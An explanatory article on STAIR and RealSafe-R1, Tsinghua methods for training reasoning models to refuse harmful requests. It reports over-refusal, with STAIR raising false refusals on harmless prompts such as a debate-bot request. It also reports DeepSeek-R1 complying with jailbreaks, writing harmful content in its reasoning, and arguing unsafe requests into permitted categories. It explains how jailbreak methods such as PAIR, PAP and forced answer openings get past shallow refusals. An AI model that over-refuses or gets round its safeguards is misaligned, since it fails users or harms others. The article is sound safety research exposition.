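# Tsinghua University's safety-aligned reasoning models of 2025: STAIR and RealSafe-R1

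## Reasoning models, their safety problem and the Tsinghua groups

STAIR and RealSafe-R1 are methods for training language models to refuse harmful requests by reasoning about the risk first. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing published both in 2025 with the company RealAI and other partners. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, and teaches them to examine a request step by step before answering. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from models that already reason, the small versions of DeepSeek-R1, and retrains them on examples of reasoning that ends in a refusal.

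### Reasoning models and distillation

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought (its intermediate reasoning) before the final answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and made the weights free to download.

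DeepSeek built R1 mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question many times and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct answers and for keeping to a set format, with no reward for avoiding harm. Its accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a safety reward from a second model, which was trained on 106,000 labelled examples to score answers as safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

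R1 is too large for most people to run, so DeepSeek also made distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. It trained open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts a model's weights to make the example answers to a set of prompts more probable. DeepSeek left out the reinforcement learning stage for the distilled models, so they never received the safety reward directly. Whatever caution they have comes from their original training or from imitating R1.

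Direct preference optimization (DPO), the other relevant training technique, uses pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one better and one worse. It trains the model to raise the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from drifting too far.

### Why a quick refusal fails

Safety alignment is training that makes a model decline harmful requests while still helping with others. Developers usually show a chat model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. This training can be shallow, mainly affecting the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to a set of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I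 apologize". The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made each answer begin with an apology and "I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%.

So a stock opening phrase is nearly enough to make a base model look safe, and safety training seems to rely on this. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that aligned and base models assign to each successive token of a harmful answer. The two differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. One cause is that people rarely write training examples that start out harmful and then turn to a refusal, so a model that is prevented from refusing at the start has had little training in stopping later.

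A jailbreak is a harmful request disguised so that a safety-trained model answers it. In the STAIR paper, Zhang and colleagues apply the idea of shallow alignment to jailbreaks generally. They argue that a model that refuses by reflex has no other defence when a disguise gets past that reflex, so it should analyse the request before deciding. This goes somewhat beyond the original evidence. Qi's experiments mostly concern attacks that interfere with how an answer begins, whereas a good disguise may work because the model does not identify the request as harmful. Reasoning could plausibly help in both cases, but for different reasons, and in the second only if it leads the model to identify the harm.

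The diagnosis has lasted. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper from October 2026, still describes the safety alignment of current language models as shallow.

### How safe was DeepSeek-R1?

Most evidence from early 2025 suggested that reasoning models were less safe than comparable non-reasoning models. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, published that February, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared R1 and its 70-billion-parameter distilled version with their closest non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 respectively. They also tested o3-mini, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI, for comparison. The main tests used 5,694 prompts drawn from regulations and company policies (AirBench), 377 requests for help with cyberattacks (MITRE), 500 attempts to misuse a model that can run code, and 200 simulated conversations that asked the model to phish a victim. GPT-4o judged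 most of the answers. The figures are the percentage of safe responses.

| Model | AirBench | MITRE | Running code | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

The gap between R1 and o3-mini is large throughout and largest in the cybersecurity tests. Part of it may come from protections around o3-mini that outsiders cannot see, a limitation Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison between Llama and its distilled version is cleaner because both are open models with the same architecture. The distilled model is less safe in all four columns, apparently because fine-tuning on R1's reasoning undid some of Llama's safety training.

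The distilled model did better than the original Llama, however, on a separate set of 810 jailbreak prompts. Attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time against the distilled model and 82.1% of the time against the original. The rate was 73.9% for R1 and 56.6% for o3-mini, so no model in the study handled disguised requests well.

R1 usually refused a request when its chain of thought identified safety concerns and concluded that the request was unacceptable. It complied when the chain of thought included no such concerns or justified doing the task. The chain of thought therefore looked like a promising place to intervene. It was also a hazard itself, because R1 sometimes wrote harmful material while reasoning and then refused in the final answer. On the code-running test, 49.6% of R1's final answers were safe, compared with 38.9% of its chains of thought.

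DeepSeek's own assessment came later and sounds milder. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rate the model's inherent safety as "generally at a moderate level", comparable with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper's detailed safety report supports this rating for plain questions. On 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and GPT-4o 22.0%.

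When DeepSeek disguised the same questions with templates from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks, R1's share of unsafe responses rose to 85.9%, while GPT-4o's rose only to 30.4%. DeepSeek's online service adds an outside filter, which flags suspicious conversations by keyword and has another model review them. With that filter, the unsafe share under jailbreaks was 4.3%. Comparing the unfiltered R1 with GPT-4o is a little unfair to R1, since the GPT-4o figures include whatever filters OpenAI runs. But anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without the filter, so 85.9% is the relevant figure for them.

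These findings describe models from early 2025, and open-weight reasoning models have improved since. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026), a study by researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models with between 3 and 235 billion parameters. The three safest were all open-weight reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The study attributes their robustness to built-in reasoning and self-reflection. It also warns that distillation and other later training may systematically weaken safety, a problem Zhou's group had measured a year earlier.

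### Deliberative alignment and the safety tax

OpenAI published a way of using reasoning for safety before R1 appeared. *Deliberative alignment* (20 December 2024) attributes safety failures to two features of ordinary safety training: models must respond instantly, and they must infer the rules from examples without reading them. Deliberative alignment teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering.

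The procedure begins with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety data. OpenAI gives this model harmful and borderline prompts along with the relevant policy text, and collects chains of thought that refer to the policy. A second model with access to the policies filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the first model on the filtered examples, so that it learns to recall the policies unaided. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model to provide the reward. OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and was less prone to over-refusal, or declining harmless requests.

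The recipe requires a model that can already reason well. STAIR tries to avoid this requirement by developing reasoning ability and safety together in a small chat model. RealSafe-R1 applies a simplified version of the recipe to models that lacked o1's safety training.

The second idea is a warning about cost. In March 2025, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, showed that safety training can damage a reasoning model's ability to reason. Researchers had studied an "alignment tax" on language models since 2021; this was the version for reasoning models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives a formal definition. If $J(\theta_0)$ is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, the safety tax is

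$$\max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr).$$

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They tried two kinds of example. One had a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other came from SafeChain, an existing dataset with long chains of thought. They measured harm as the share of harmful answers to 1,000 test questions, and reasoning as average accuracy on two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

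Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4% on reasoning and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful questions. The short refusals cut the harmful share to 0.8%, but reasoning accuracy fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the Qwen model from which s1.1 was made. SafeChain lowered accuracy only to 56.3%, but the harmful share was still 30.8%. The AIME part of the average has only 30 problems and is noisy, but noise cannot explain the fall from 91.6% to 48.8% on the 500-problem mathematics test with the short refusals.

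Other kinds of safety training might do less damage to reasoning, since the study tested only one fairly aggressive setup, with safety examples alone and nothing mixed in to preserve reasoning. Its results for the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 also suggest this. Training on SafeChain lowered that model's accuracy on GPQA by a single point, from 55.6% to 54.6%. The SafeChain examples had themselves come from a distilled R1 model, and Huang and colleagues conjectured that training data resembling a model's own output does less damage. The safety gain was small too, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%, so this did not yet show that a model could become safe and keep its reasoning ability. RealSafe-R1 takes up the same conjecture, using safety examples written by R1 itself.

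*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists RealSafe-R1 among the attempts to reduce the safety tax through better training data. Efforts to improve safety without this tax continued with *SAVeR$^2$* in November 2026.

### The people and the dates

Yichi Zhang of Tsinghua is the first author of both papers, and Yinpeng Dong, also at Tsinghua, is a co-author of both. Their Tsinghua colleague Jun Zhu is the last author of STAIR but not an author of RealSafe-R1. Beihang University and RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also contributed to both projects. The STAIR paper lists RealAI as a second affiliation for all three men. STAIR also had co-authors at the technology companies Alibaba and Baichuan, and RealSafe-R1 had co-authors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

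Zhang and colleagues posted the STAIR preprint on 4 February 2025, weeks after the release of R1, and revised it on 27 June. ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, selected it for an oral presentation at its July meeting. The RealSafe-R1 paper followed on 14 April. It cites Zhou's assessment and the safety tax paper, both already out by then, as part of its motivation.

### Three safety tests

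Both papers rely on StrongREJECT, XSTest and WildChat, which measure different things.

StrongREJECT grades how far an answer would actually serve a harmful request. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it because earlier tests counted almost any answer without a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even when the answer was useless. It has 313 requests in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. A language model acts as judge. It records whether the answer is a refusal (1 or 0) and marks how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale converted to the range 0 to 1. The harmful score is then

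$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0. An answer with the middle mark for specificity (0.5) and the top mark for conviction (1) scores 0.75. On 1,361 answers, the automatic score differed from human grades by 0.077 on average. RealSafe-R1 reports this harmful score, where lower is safer, while STAIR subtracts it from one to get a goodness score, where higher is safer.

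The score reflects both whether a model complies and how capable it is. A weak model that complies but produces nonsense gets the same 0 as a model that refuses, so a small model's low harmful score does not by itself show that it refuses harmful requests.

Both papers also report StrongREJECT results for requests disguised by two automated rewriting methods. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly revises a request based on the target model's replies. PAP rewrites the request using persuasion techniques, and the variant in these papers misrepresents the request's purpose. STAIR's headline figure averages the goodness scores under the two methods, while RealSafe-R1 reports them separately.

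*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about the best way to gut a fish. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. An answer counts as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Results on both sets need to be considered together, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the unsafe prompts. In Zhou's assessment, R1 fully complied with 96.0% of the safe prompts before any retraining, so safety training could introduce over-refusal.

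WildChat is a large collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and both papers use harmful requests from it. For RealSafe-R1, Zhang and colleagues select 254 such requests from about 650,000 conversations and report how often a model refuses them. These prompts are closer to what users type than those in the other two tests. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how harmful an answer is, and the selection includes no harmless requests, so it can't show whether a model refuses too much.

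## Teaching a chat model to reason about risk: STAIR

STAIR, a loose acronym for "Safety Alignment with Introspective Reasoning", starts with chat models that answer at once. Zhang and colleagues first tried the simplest fix, telling the model to think step by step. Llama could already reason when asked to, but the reasoning didn't make it safer. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 85.6% to 87.1%, while its goodness score under disguised requests fell slightly, from 0.41 to 0.38.

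STAIR therefore trains the reasoning itself. The model first learns a step-by-step format from GPT-4o's answers, then improves through three rounds of search and training on its own output. A separate scoring model can also guide it when it answers users. The training prompts come from a pool of 50,000: 22,000 harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakV-28k, and 25,000 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback.

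### Learning the format from GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 10,000 of the harmful requests and 10,000 of the ordinary instructions. They prompted it to analyse the problem, reason in titled steps and then give a final answer. If a risk came up, GPT-4o was to switch to examining it and, if the request was unsafe, refuse clearly. Special markers enclose each step so software can later process the steps one at a time.

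Zhang and colleagues removed badly formatted and unsafe answers, which left slightly fewer than 20,000 examples. They fine-tuned each chat model on these for three passes. In one example they released with their code, a user asks how to poison a boss. The first step is to identify the intent to harm someone, the next is to consider law and ethics, and the final answer is a refusal with a suggestion to seek help.

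### Searching for better reasoning

The fine-tuned model now generates its own training data through Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and scores each step by how its continuations turn out. The prompt is the root of the tree and every node below it is one reasoning step. For each prompt, the search repeats this loop 200 times:

1. Start at the prompt and move down the tree, taking the step with the highest selection score at each fork, until there are no further steps to choose from.
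2. If the search has visited this last step before and it isn't a final answer, have the model write four possible next steps and pick one at random.
3. Have the model continue from there to a final answer.
4. Score the final answer and update the average reward of every step on the path to it.

The selection score is

$$v + 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $v$ is the step's average reward so far, $n$ is the number of visits to it, and $N$ is the number of visits to its parent. The square root is a bonus for steps that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the parent has had 20 visits. A step with an average reward of 1.0 and 4 visits scores 2.30, while a step with an average of 1.5 and 12 visits scores 2.25. The search takes the step with the lower average because four visits are weak evidence against it. If the next visit leaves its average at 1.0, its score drops to about 2.17 and the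 search goes back to the other step.

### A reward for safety and helpfulness

Tree search for mathematics can reward correct answers. Safety is harder, because detailed instructions for a crime are very helpful to the person asking. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine a safety rating $S$ and a helpfulness rating $H$, both between −1 and 1, into one reward:

$$R = S \cdot H + 2S.$$

They wanted the reward to have three properties:

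- **Safety first.** Any safe answer ($S > 0$) earns more than any unsafe one ($S < 0$).
- **Helpfulness counts in both directions.** More helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one.
- **Either rating can work alone.** At some fixed value of $S$, differences in $R$ equal differences in $H$. At some fixed value of $H$, differences in $R$ equal differences in $S$.

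A theorem in the paper finds the rewards that satisfy the last two properties, assuming that the effect of helpfulness on the reward depends only on safety. Call that effect $F(S)$. The reward must then have the form $F(S)\cdot H + G(S)$, where $G$ is some function of safety alone. Let $C_2$ be the fixed value of $H$ at which the reward has to follow $S$ one for one. This requires $C_2F(S) + G(S) = S + c$ for some constant $c$, and so

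$$R = F(S)\cdot H + S - C_2F(S) + c.$$

$F$ must also have the same sign as $S$ and equal 1 at the fixed value of $S$ where the reward follows $H$. The simple choice $F(S) = S$, with $C_2 = -1$ and $c = 0$, gives $S \cdot H + 2S$.

The reward puts safety first, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this. It factors into $S(H + 2)$, and $H + 2$ is at least 1, so $R$ always has the sign of $S$. The 2 matters because with $C_2 = 0$ the reward would be $S(H + 1)$, and a refusal with the lowest helpfulness rating would earn 0, the same as an equally unhelpful unsafe answer.

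In practice the safety rating is a verdict of safe or unsafe, so $S$ is 1 or −1:

| Answer | S | H | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and as helpful as possible | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe but useless | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe and useless | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe and as helpful as possible | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Refusing a harmless question is safe but unhelpful, so it receives a reward of about 1, while a good answer receives up to 3. The reward therefore discourages over-refusal, provided the safety ratings are correct.

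The model in training rates its own final answers. It scores helpfulness from 1 to 5 and judges safety with a separate prompt. A wrong safety judgment flips the sign of the whole reward. If the model marks detailed criminal instructions as safe, they earn 3, which is more than a refusal earns. A good answer to a harmless question earns −3, less than a refusal, if the model marks the answer as unsafe. Averaging over many answers reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of a consistent bias.

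The ratings are likely to be biased towards refusal. The rating prompt tells the model to mark any answer to a harmful question as unsafe unless it directly refuses. The ICML version of the paper also discloses a supplementary rule, absent from the preprint, that looks for the word "sorry" and considers the length of the response. This rule means that the rounds use some outside signals, although the paper suggests elsewhere that they use none.

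The exact reward formula seems to matter little. In a small test with 2,000 prompts and one round of training, four versions all raised Llama's goodness score from 0.654 to between 0.663 and 0.675. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the three properties are what matters. That is plausible, but every version included safety, so the test doesn't show how much worse an ordinary helpfulness reward would do.

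### Training on single steps

After the search, Zhang and colleagues select pairs of steps that continue the same partial reasoning. The average rewards of the two steps must differ by more than a set threshold, and the better step must also exceed a minimum of its own. They then apply DPO to these pairs. For a prompt $x$, the shared reasoning so far $s$, a better next step $z^w$ and a worse one $z^l$, the loss is

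$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^w \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^w \mid x, s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^l \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^l \mid x, s)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of a step under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it under a frozen copy of that model from the start of the round. Each fraction shows how much more or less likely the step has become. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much weight a change in probability gets.

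At the start of a round, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1, doubling the probability of the better step and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to 0.626. Because the two steps share everything before them, the training signal applies to the point where the reasoning improved or went wrong. Comparing whole answers would also reward or penalise steps unrelated to the outcome. A small added SFT loss keeps the model in the step-by-step format.

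The updated model then runs a new search, and the cycle repeats for three rounds. Each round uses 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones. The first round includes no jailbreaks, the second includes 1,000, and the third includes 2,000. The full training takes 30 hours on eight Nvidia A800 graphics processors, and the searches take up most of that time.

### Searching while answering

The search trees have a further use. Zhang and colleagues took 70,000 pairs from them to train a process reward model, which scores partly finished reasoning as well as final answers. They built it from the final Llama model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single score. If $r$ is that score, the loss for a better partial solution $s^w$ and a worse one $s^l$ is

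$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, s^w) - r(x, s^l)\bigr),$$

which falls as the gap between their scores grows. These pairs come from the same depth in a tree but need not share a parent.

The process reward model can guide answers in two ways. In Best-of-N, the language model writes $N$ complete answers and the process reward model picks the one with the highest score. In beam search, the process reward model scores the partial answers after every step and keeps only the best, for example two, each of which the language model then continues in four ways. Both methods leave the language model's weights unchanged but slow down generation. With Best-of-8, the average time per StrongREJECT prompt rose from 0.31 to 1.07 seconds.

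### What Zhang and colleagues measured

The main results compare STAIR with four other training methods. The SFT and DPO baselines use the full prompt pool with conventional answers and direct refusals. SACPO applies DPO in two stages to limit the conflict between safety and helpfulness. Self-Rewarding trains a model on complete answers it has written and rated itself, without the step-by-step format. The table gives the figures for Llama, with no search at answering time.

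| Llama-3.1-8B | Goodness, disguised requests | XSTest unsafe prompts refused (%) | WildChat refused (%) | GSM8K (%) | AlpacaEval wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 88.0 | 47.9 | 85.6 | 25.6 |
| SFT | 0.47 | 94.5 | 50.7 | 72.0 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 0.51 | 86.0 | 54.8 | 84.2 | 15.3 |
| SACPO | 0.73 | 88.5 | 58.5 | 86.5 | 20.4 |
| Self-Rewarding | 0.46 | 99.0 | 49.8 | 88.1 | 26.4 |
| STAIR, format training only | 0.65 | 85.5 | 50.7 | 86.1 | 31.2 |
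| STAIR, after three rounds | 0.88 | 99.0 | 69.9 | 87.6 | 38.7 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge whether answers to everyday instructions are better than GPT-4's. Conventional safety training sharply lowered Llama's score, while STAIR raised it. The Self-Rewarding model refused as many of XSTest's plainly harmful prompts as STAIR did, but scored only 0.46 when requests were disguised. This supports the argument that quick refusals carry over poorly to jailbreaks. The final Llama model still answered about 66 of the 219 highly toxic prompts in the WildChat test.

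Qwen's goodness score rose from 0.38 to 0.85, compared with 0.56 for the best baseline. Its refusal rate on WildChat increased from 47.5% to 80.6%, and its AlpacaEval win rate from 20.1% to 26.3%. The safety training did slightly reduce its mathematical performance, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 87.5% to 85.8%.

Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's step-by-step answers, before any self-improvement, produced about half of Llama's total gain in goodness on disguised requests and three quarters of Qwen's. On WildChat, this fine-tuning alone raised Llama's refusals by less than three points, and the three rounds of self-improvement made most of the difference.

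When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on equal numbers of examples from the same trees, one round of DPO on single steps raised its goodness score from 0.65 to 0.70, a modest improvement over the 0.67 from DPO on complete answers. SFT on the best complete answers lowered the score to 0.62.

Repeating the search matters more. A model trained on all the prompts in a single round scored 0.73, compared with 0.88 for one trained over three successive rounds. Training for three passes over the first round's data gave only 0.67, although that data contained no jailbreaks. Successive rounds probably help because a better model produces better reasoning to train on in the next round.

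The evidence for the process reward model is weaker. Using it for Best-of-4 after the first round gave a goodness score of 0.738 and an AlpacaEval result of 33.1%, against 0.737 and 32.0% with the language model's own ratings. But the final model's AlpacaEval result is 38.7% in the main table and 36.0% in this comparison, so a one-point gap means little. The stronger reason for a separate model is that it can score unfinished reasoning, which beam search requires.

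### Comparisons with deliberative alignment and Claude 3.5

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce OpenAI's deliberative alignment on OpenO1 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1, two small reasoning models built on Llama. They had o1-preview draft safety policies, edited them by hand, and asked each model to reason about STAIR's safety prompts using the relevant policy. They then used the successful refusals for supervised fine-tuning.

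The distilled R1's goodness score rose from 0.56 to 0.98 on undisguised requests, but only from 0.33 to 0.58 on disguised ones, where STAIR scored 0.88 and OpenO1 scored 0.41.

The reproduction is not a fair test of OpenAI's method, because OpenAI had a much stronger reasoning model and the reproduction omits the reinforcement learning stage. Zhang and colleagues list both as possible reasons for the weak results. STAIR after format training alone is a closer match, since it is also just SFT on reasoning examples. It scores 0.65, only moderately ahead of the distilled R1's 0.58. The reproduction also left the distilled R1's GSM8K accuracy almost unchanged at 91.1%, higher than STAIR's 87.6%.

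In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim that STAIR, with extra computation at answering time, makes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about as safe against popular jailbreaks as Claude 3.5, Anthropic's commercial model. With beam search, Llama averaged 0.939 across two jailbreaks, and Claude 3.5 averaged 0.936. Llama scored higher against PAP, which uses persuasion (0.979 to 0.959), and lower against PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt (0.899 to 0.913). Without beam search, Llama averaged 0.880, which was also below the older Claude 3's 0.916. The beam search result is comparable to Claude 3.5's, but it covers only two kinds of jailbreak.

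### How far the evidence goes

Zhang and colleagues show that STAIR resists PAIR and PAP, two ways of disguising a request. They do not directly test whether it can recover from a bad start to its answer, although the evidence for shallow alignment comes mostly from attacks on the start of the answer. Some PAIR prompts ask the model to open with "Sure, I'm happy to help", but none of the tests forces such an opening into the answer.

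GPT-4o wrote the reasoning examples for STAIR and also graded the StrongREJECT answers, so it may favour answers that resemble its own. I expect this to matter little for the comparison with SFT and DPO, because those baselines also learned from refusals written by GPT-4o, and a plain refusal is easy to recognise. It could matter more for the comparison with Claude, where the difference is only 0.003. The results are also limited to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues ran the ablations and answer-time search only on Llama.

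The evaluation's largest gap is in measuring over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues used only XSTest's unsafe prompts, according to the ICML paper's appendix. The other three safety tests also give credit only for refusals, so a model that had only become quicker to refuse would do well on all four. The AlpacaEval results rule out indiscriminate refusal, but that test uses everyday instructions and reveals little about how the model handles harmless questions that sound dangerous.

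One of the paper's examples shows the problem. The original request is for a bot that spreads hate speech, and the disguised version is for a social media bot that takes controversial positions for a debate class. The DPO baseline complies. STAIR refuses, citing the platform's terms of service and the chance that provocative posts could spread misinformation or hate speech. A teacher who sincerely wanted a debate bot and typed the same words would get the same refusal, so the example shows that the model is cautious but can't show that it recognized the disguised request.

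The results on InfoFlow, a test of judgement about private information, also hint that STAIR makes models refuse more harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute SACPO's collapse on that test to such over-refusal, and in STAIR's last round, Qwen's InfoFlow score fell from 0.86 to 0.76 while its WildChat refusals rose by almost 13 points. Mou, Luo and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the concern in *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, finding that STAIR raised Llama's false refusals on XSTest's safe prompts from 6.3% to 23.9%.

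## Retraining the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models: RealSafe-R1

RealSafe-R1 is a much simpler method than STAIR. It consists of one round of supervised fine-tuning on about 15,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons about a harmful request and then refuses it. Zhang and colleagues applied it to five distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and released the retrained weights.

### Getting DeepSeek-R1 to write refusals

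R1 served as the teacher although it often complied with harmful requests itself. Zhang and colleagues noticed that its chain of thought often mentions a risk even when the final answer helps. In one of their examples, a user wants to organise a large event without law enforcement finding out. R1's reasoning mentions that the plan could be illegal, but also that it could be a protest in a country with restrictive laws. The answer then recommends encrypted messaging apps and invitation-only platforms. Zhang and colleagues concluded that R1 can detect risks but lacks a clear specification of what to do about them.

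Zhang and colleagues took requests from two of STAIR's sources, PKU-SafeRLHF for direct requests and JailbreakV-28k for jailbreaks. All of them were requests that a model should plainly refuse. In each prompt, they instructed R1 to watch for illegal or unethical content while thinking. If the risk was very apparent, R1 was to conclude that it should refuse, using words like "sorry" or "cannot assist with". If there was no clear risk, it was to do what the user asked. They then discarded every response without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 direct requests and 5,000 jailbreaks.

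The filter keeps only examples that end in a refusal, so the data doesn't reflect the part of the instruction about harmless requests. It also removes any jailbreak that R1 failed to refuse despite the instruction, so the training set probably lacks the jailbreaks that are hardest to recognize.

### R1's own style, and no written policies

The distilled models learned to reason by imitating R1, so a refusal written by R1 looks much like their usual output until its conclusion. Most older safety datasets contain short answers with no reasoning. Training a reasoning model on them changes its style as well as its behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues blame this mismatch for the safety tax. In the abstract they submitted to ICML, they say that RealSafe-R1 preserves reasoning by keeping the training data "within the original distribution of generation".

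The RealSafe-R1 paper doesn't test this explanation, but Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for it in *SafeChain*. They trained the distilled 7B and 8B models on the same 40,000 instructions, paired either with safe answers from GPT-3.5 or with reasoning and answers from the 70B distilled R1. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 7B model's score fell from 39.3% to 14.5% with the GPT-3.5 answers but was 39.6% with the R1 data. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 8B model's score fell from 86.6% to 70.0% with the GPT-3.5 answers and to 83.2% with the R1 data. The comparison can't show whether the reasoning has to come from R1 in particular, because the GPT-3.5 answers included no long reasoning.

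Unlike deliberative alignment, RealSafe-R1 does not use written safety policies. Zhang and colleagues found that when R1 was given policies, it sometimes reasoned at length that an unsafe request belonged in a less restrictive category and then answered it. A plain instruction to refuse clear risks left less room for such reasoning. The drawback is that the examples cover only clear-cut cases, while much of a written policy explains how to handle borderline ones.

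Policies can work with R1 if the filtering is strict enough. In *STAR-1*, from the same month, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) wrote policies for eight categories of harm and had R1 use the relevant policies to reason through 40,961 harmful instructions. GPT-4o then scored each result for safety, for applying only the relevant policies, and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and these were cut to a balanced set of 1,000. Training the 8B distilled model on that set for five epochs raised its average safety rate on four tests from 55.7% to 94.6%, while its average on five reasoning tests fell from 56.3% to 55.2%. The low pass rate doesn't show how often R1 failed to follow the policies, because losing one point on any criterion was enough to exclude an example.

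### The training run and its relation to STAIR

Each RealSafe-R1 model was trained for a single pass over the data, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. According to the paper, the batch size was 128, so 15,000 examples give about 117 weight updates.

The files released with the models differ slightly. The log for RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-14B* shows 113 updates in 41 minutes, which fits a batch size of 128 and a slightly smaller dataset. The log for *RealSafe-R1-8B* shows 227 updates in 34 minutes. The record for *RealSafe-R1-1.5B* also shows 227 updates, and its running time and speed imply about 14,560 examples, so the 8B and 1.5B models apparently used batches of 64. The difference is probably minor, though twice as many updates at the same learning rate would change a model somewhat more.

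Accounts differ on whether RealSafe-R1 is an application of STAIR. In a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published on 22 April 2025, Yinpeng Dong presented the models as "safety aligned, based on our STAIR framework". The paper describes a looser connection. RealSafe-R1 takes its prompts from STAIR's sources and shares the idea of reasoning before refusing, but it doesn't use tree search, self-rating or DPO. Zhang and colleagues mention DPO only as a possible extension. RealSafe-R1's training most closely resembles STAIR's initial format training, although that also included ordinary instructions. The RealSafe-R1 results are therefore not evidence about the search and reward that make up most of STAIR.

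### How much safer the models became

All five retrained models had a harmful score of 0.00 on StrongREJECT's plain requests, where the 32B model had scored 0.25 before retraining. On disguised requests, the 32B model's score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under PAIR and from 0.61 to 0.10 under PAP. It fully refused 81.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, up from 26.5%.

The improvement on real conversations was smaller. The 32B model fully refused 67.8% of harmful WildChat requests, up from 49.6%, but still complied fully with about 81 of the 254. Smaller models refused more. The 1.5B model refused 92.4% of the WildChat requests and had a harmful score of 0.02 under PAIR, so it would be the safest of the five if judged only on refusing harmful requests.

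The 8B model's harmful scores were 0.25 under PAIR and 0.01 under PAP. Its average goodness score was therefore 0.87, close to the 0.88 that STAIR's Llama model reached after three rounds of search. Both models descend from Llama-3.1-8B but had different training before these experiments, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that a short fine-tuning run on R1's refusals can match STAIR against these two attacks.

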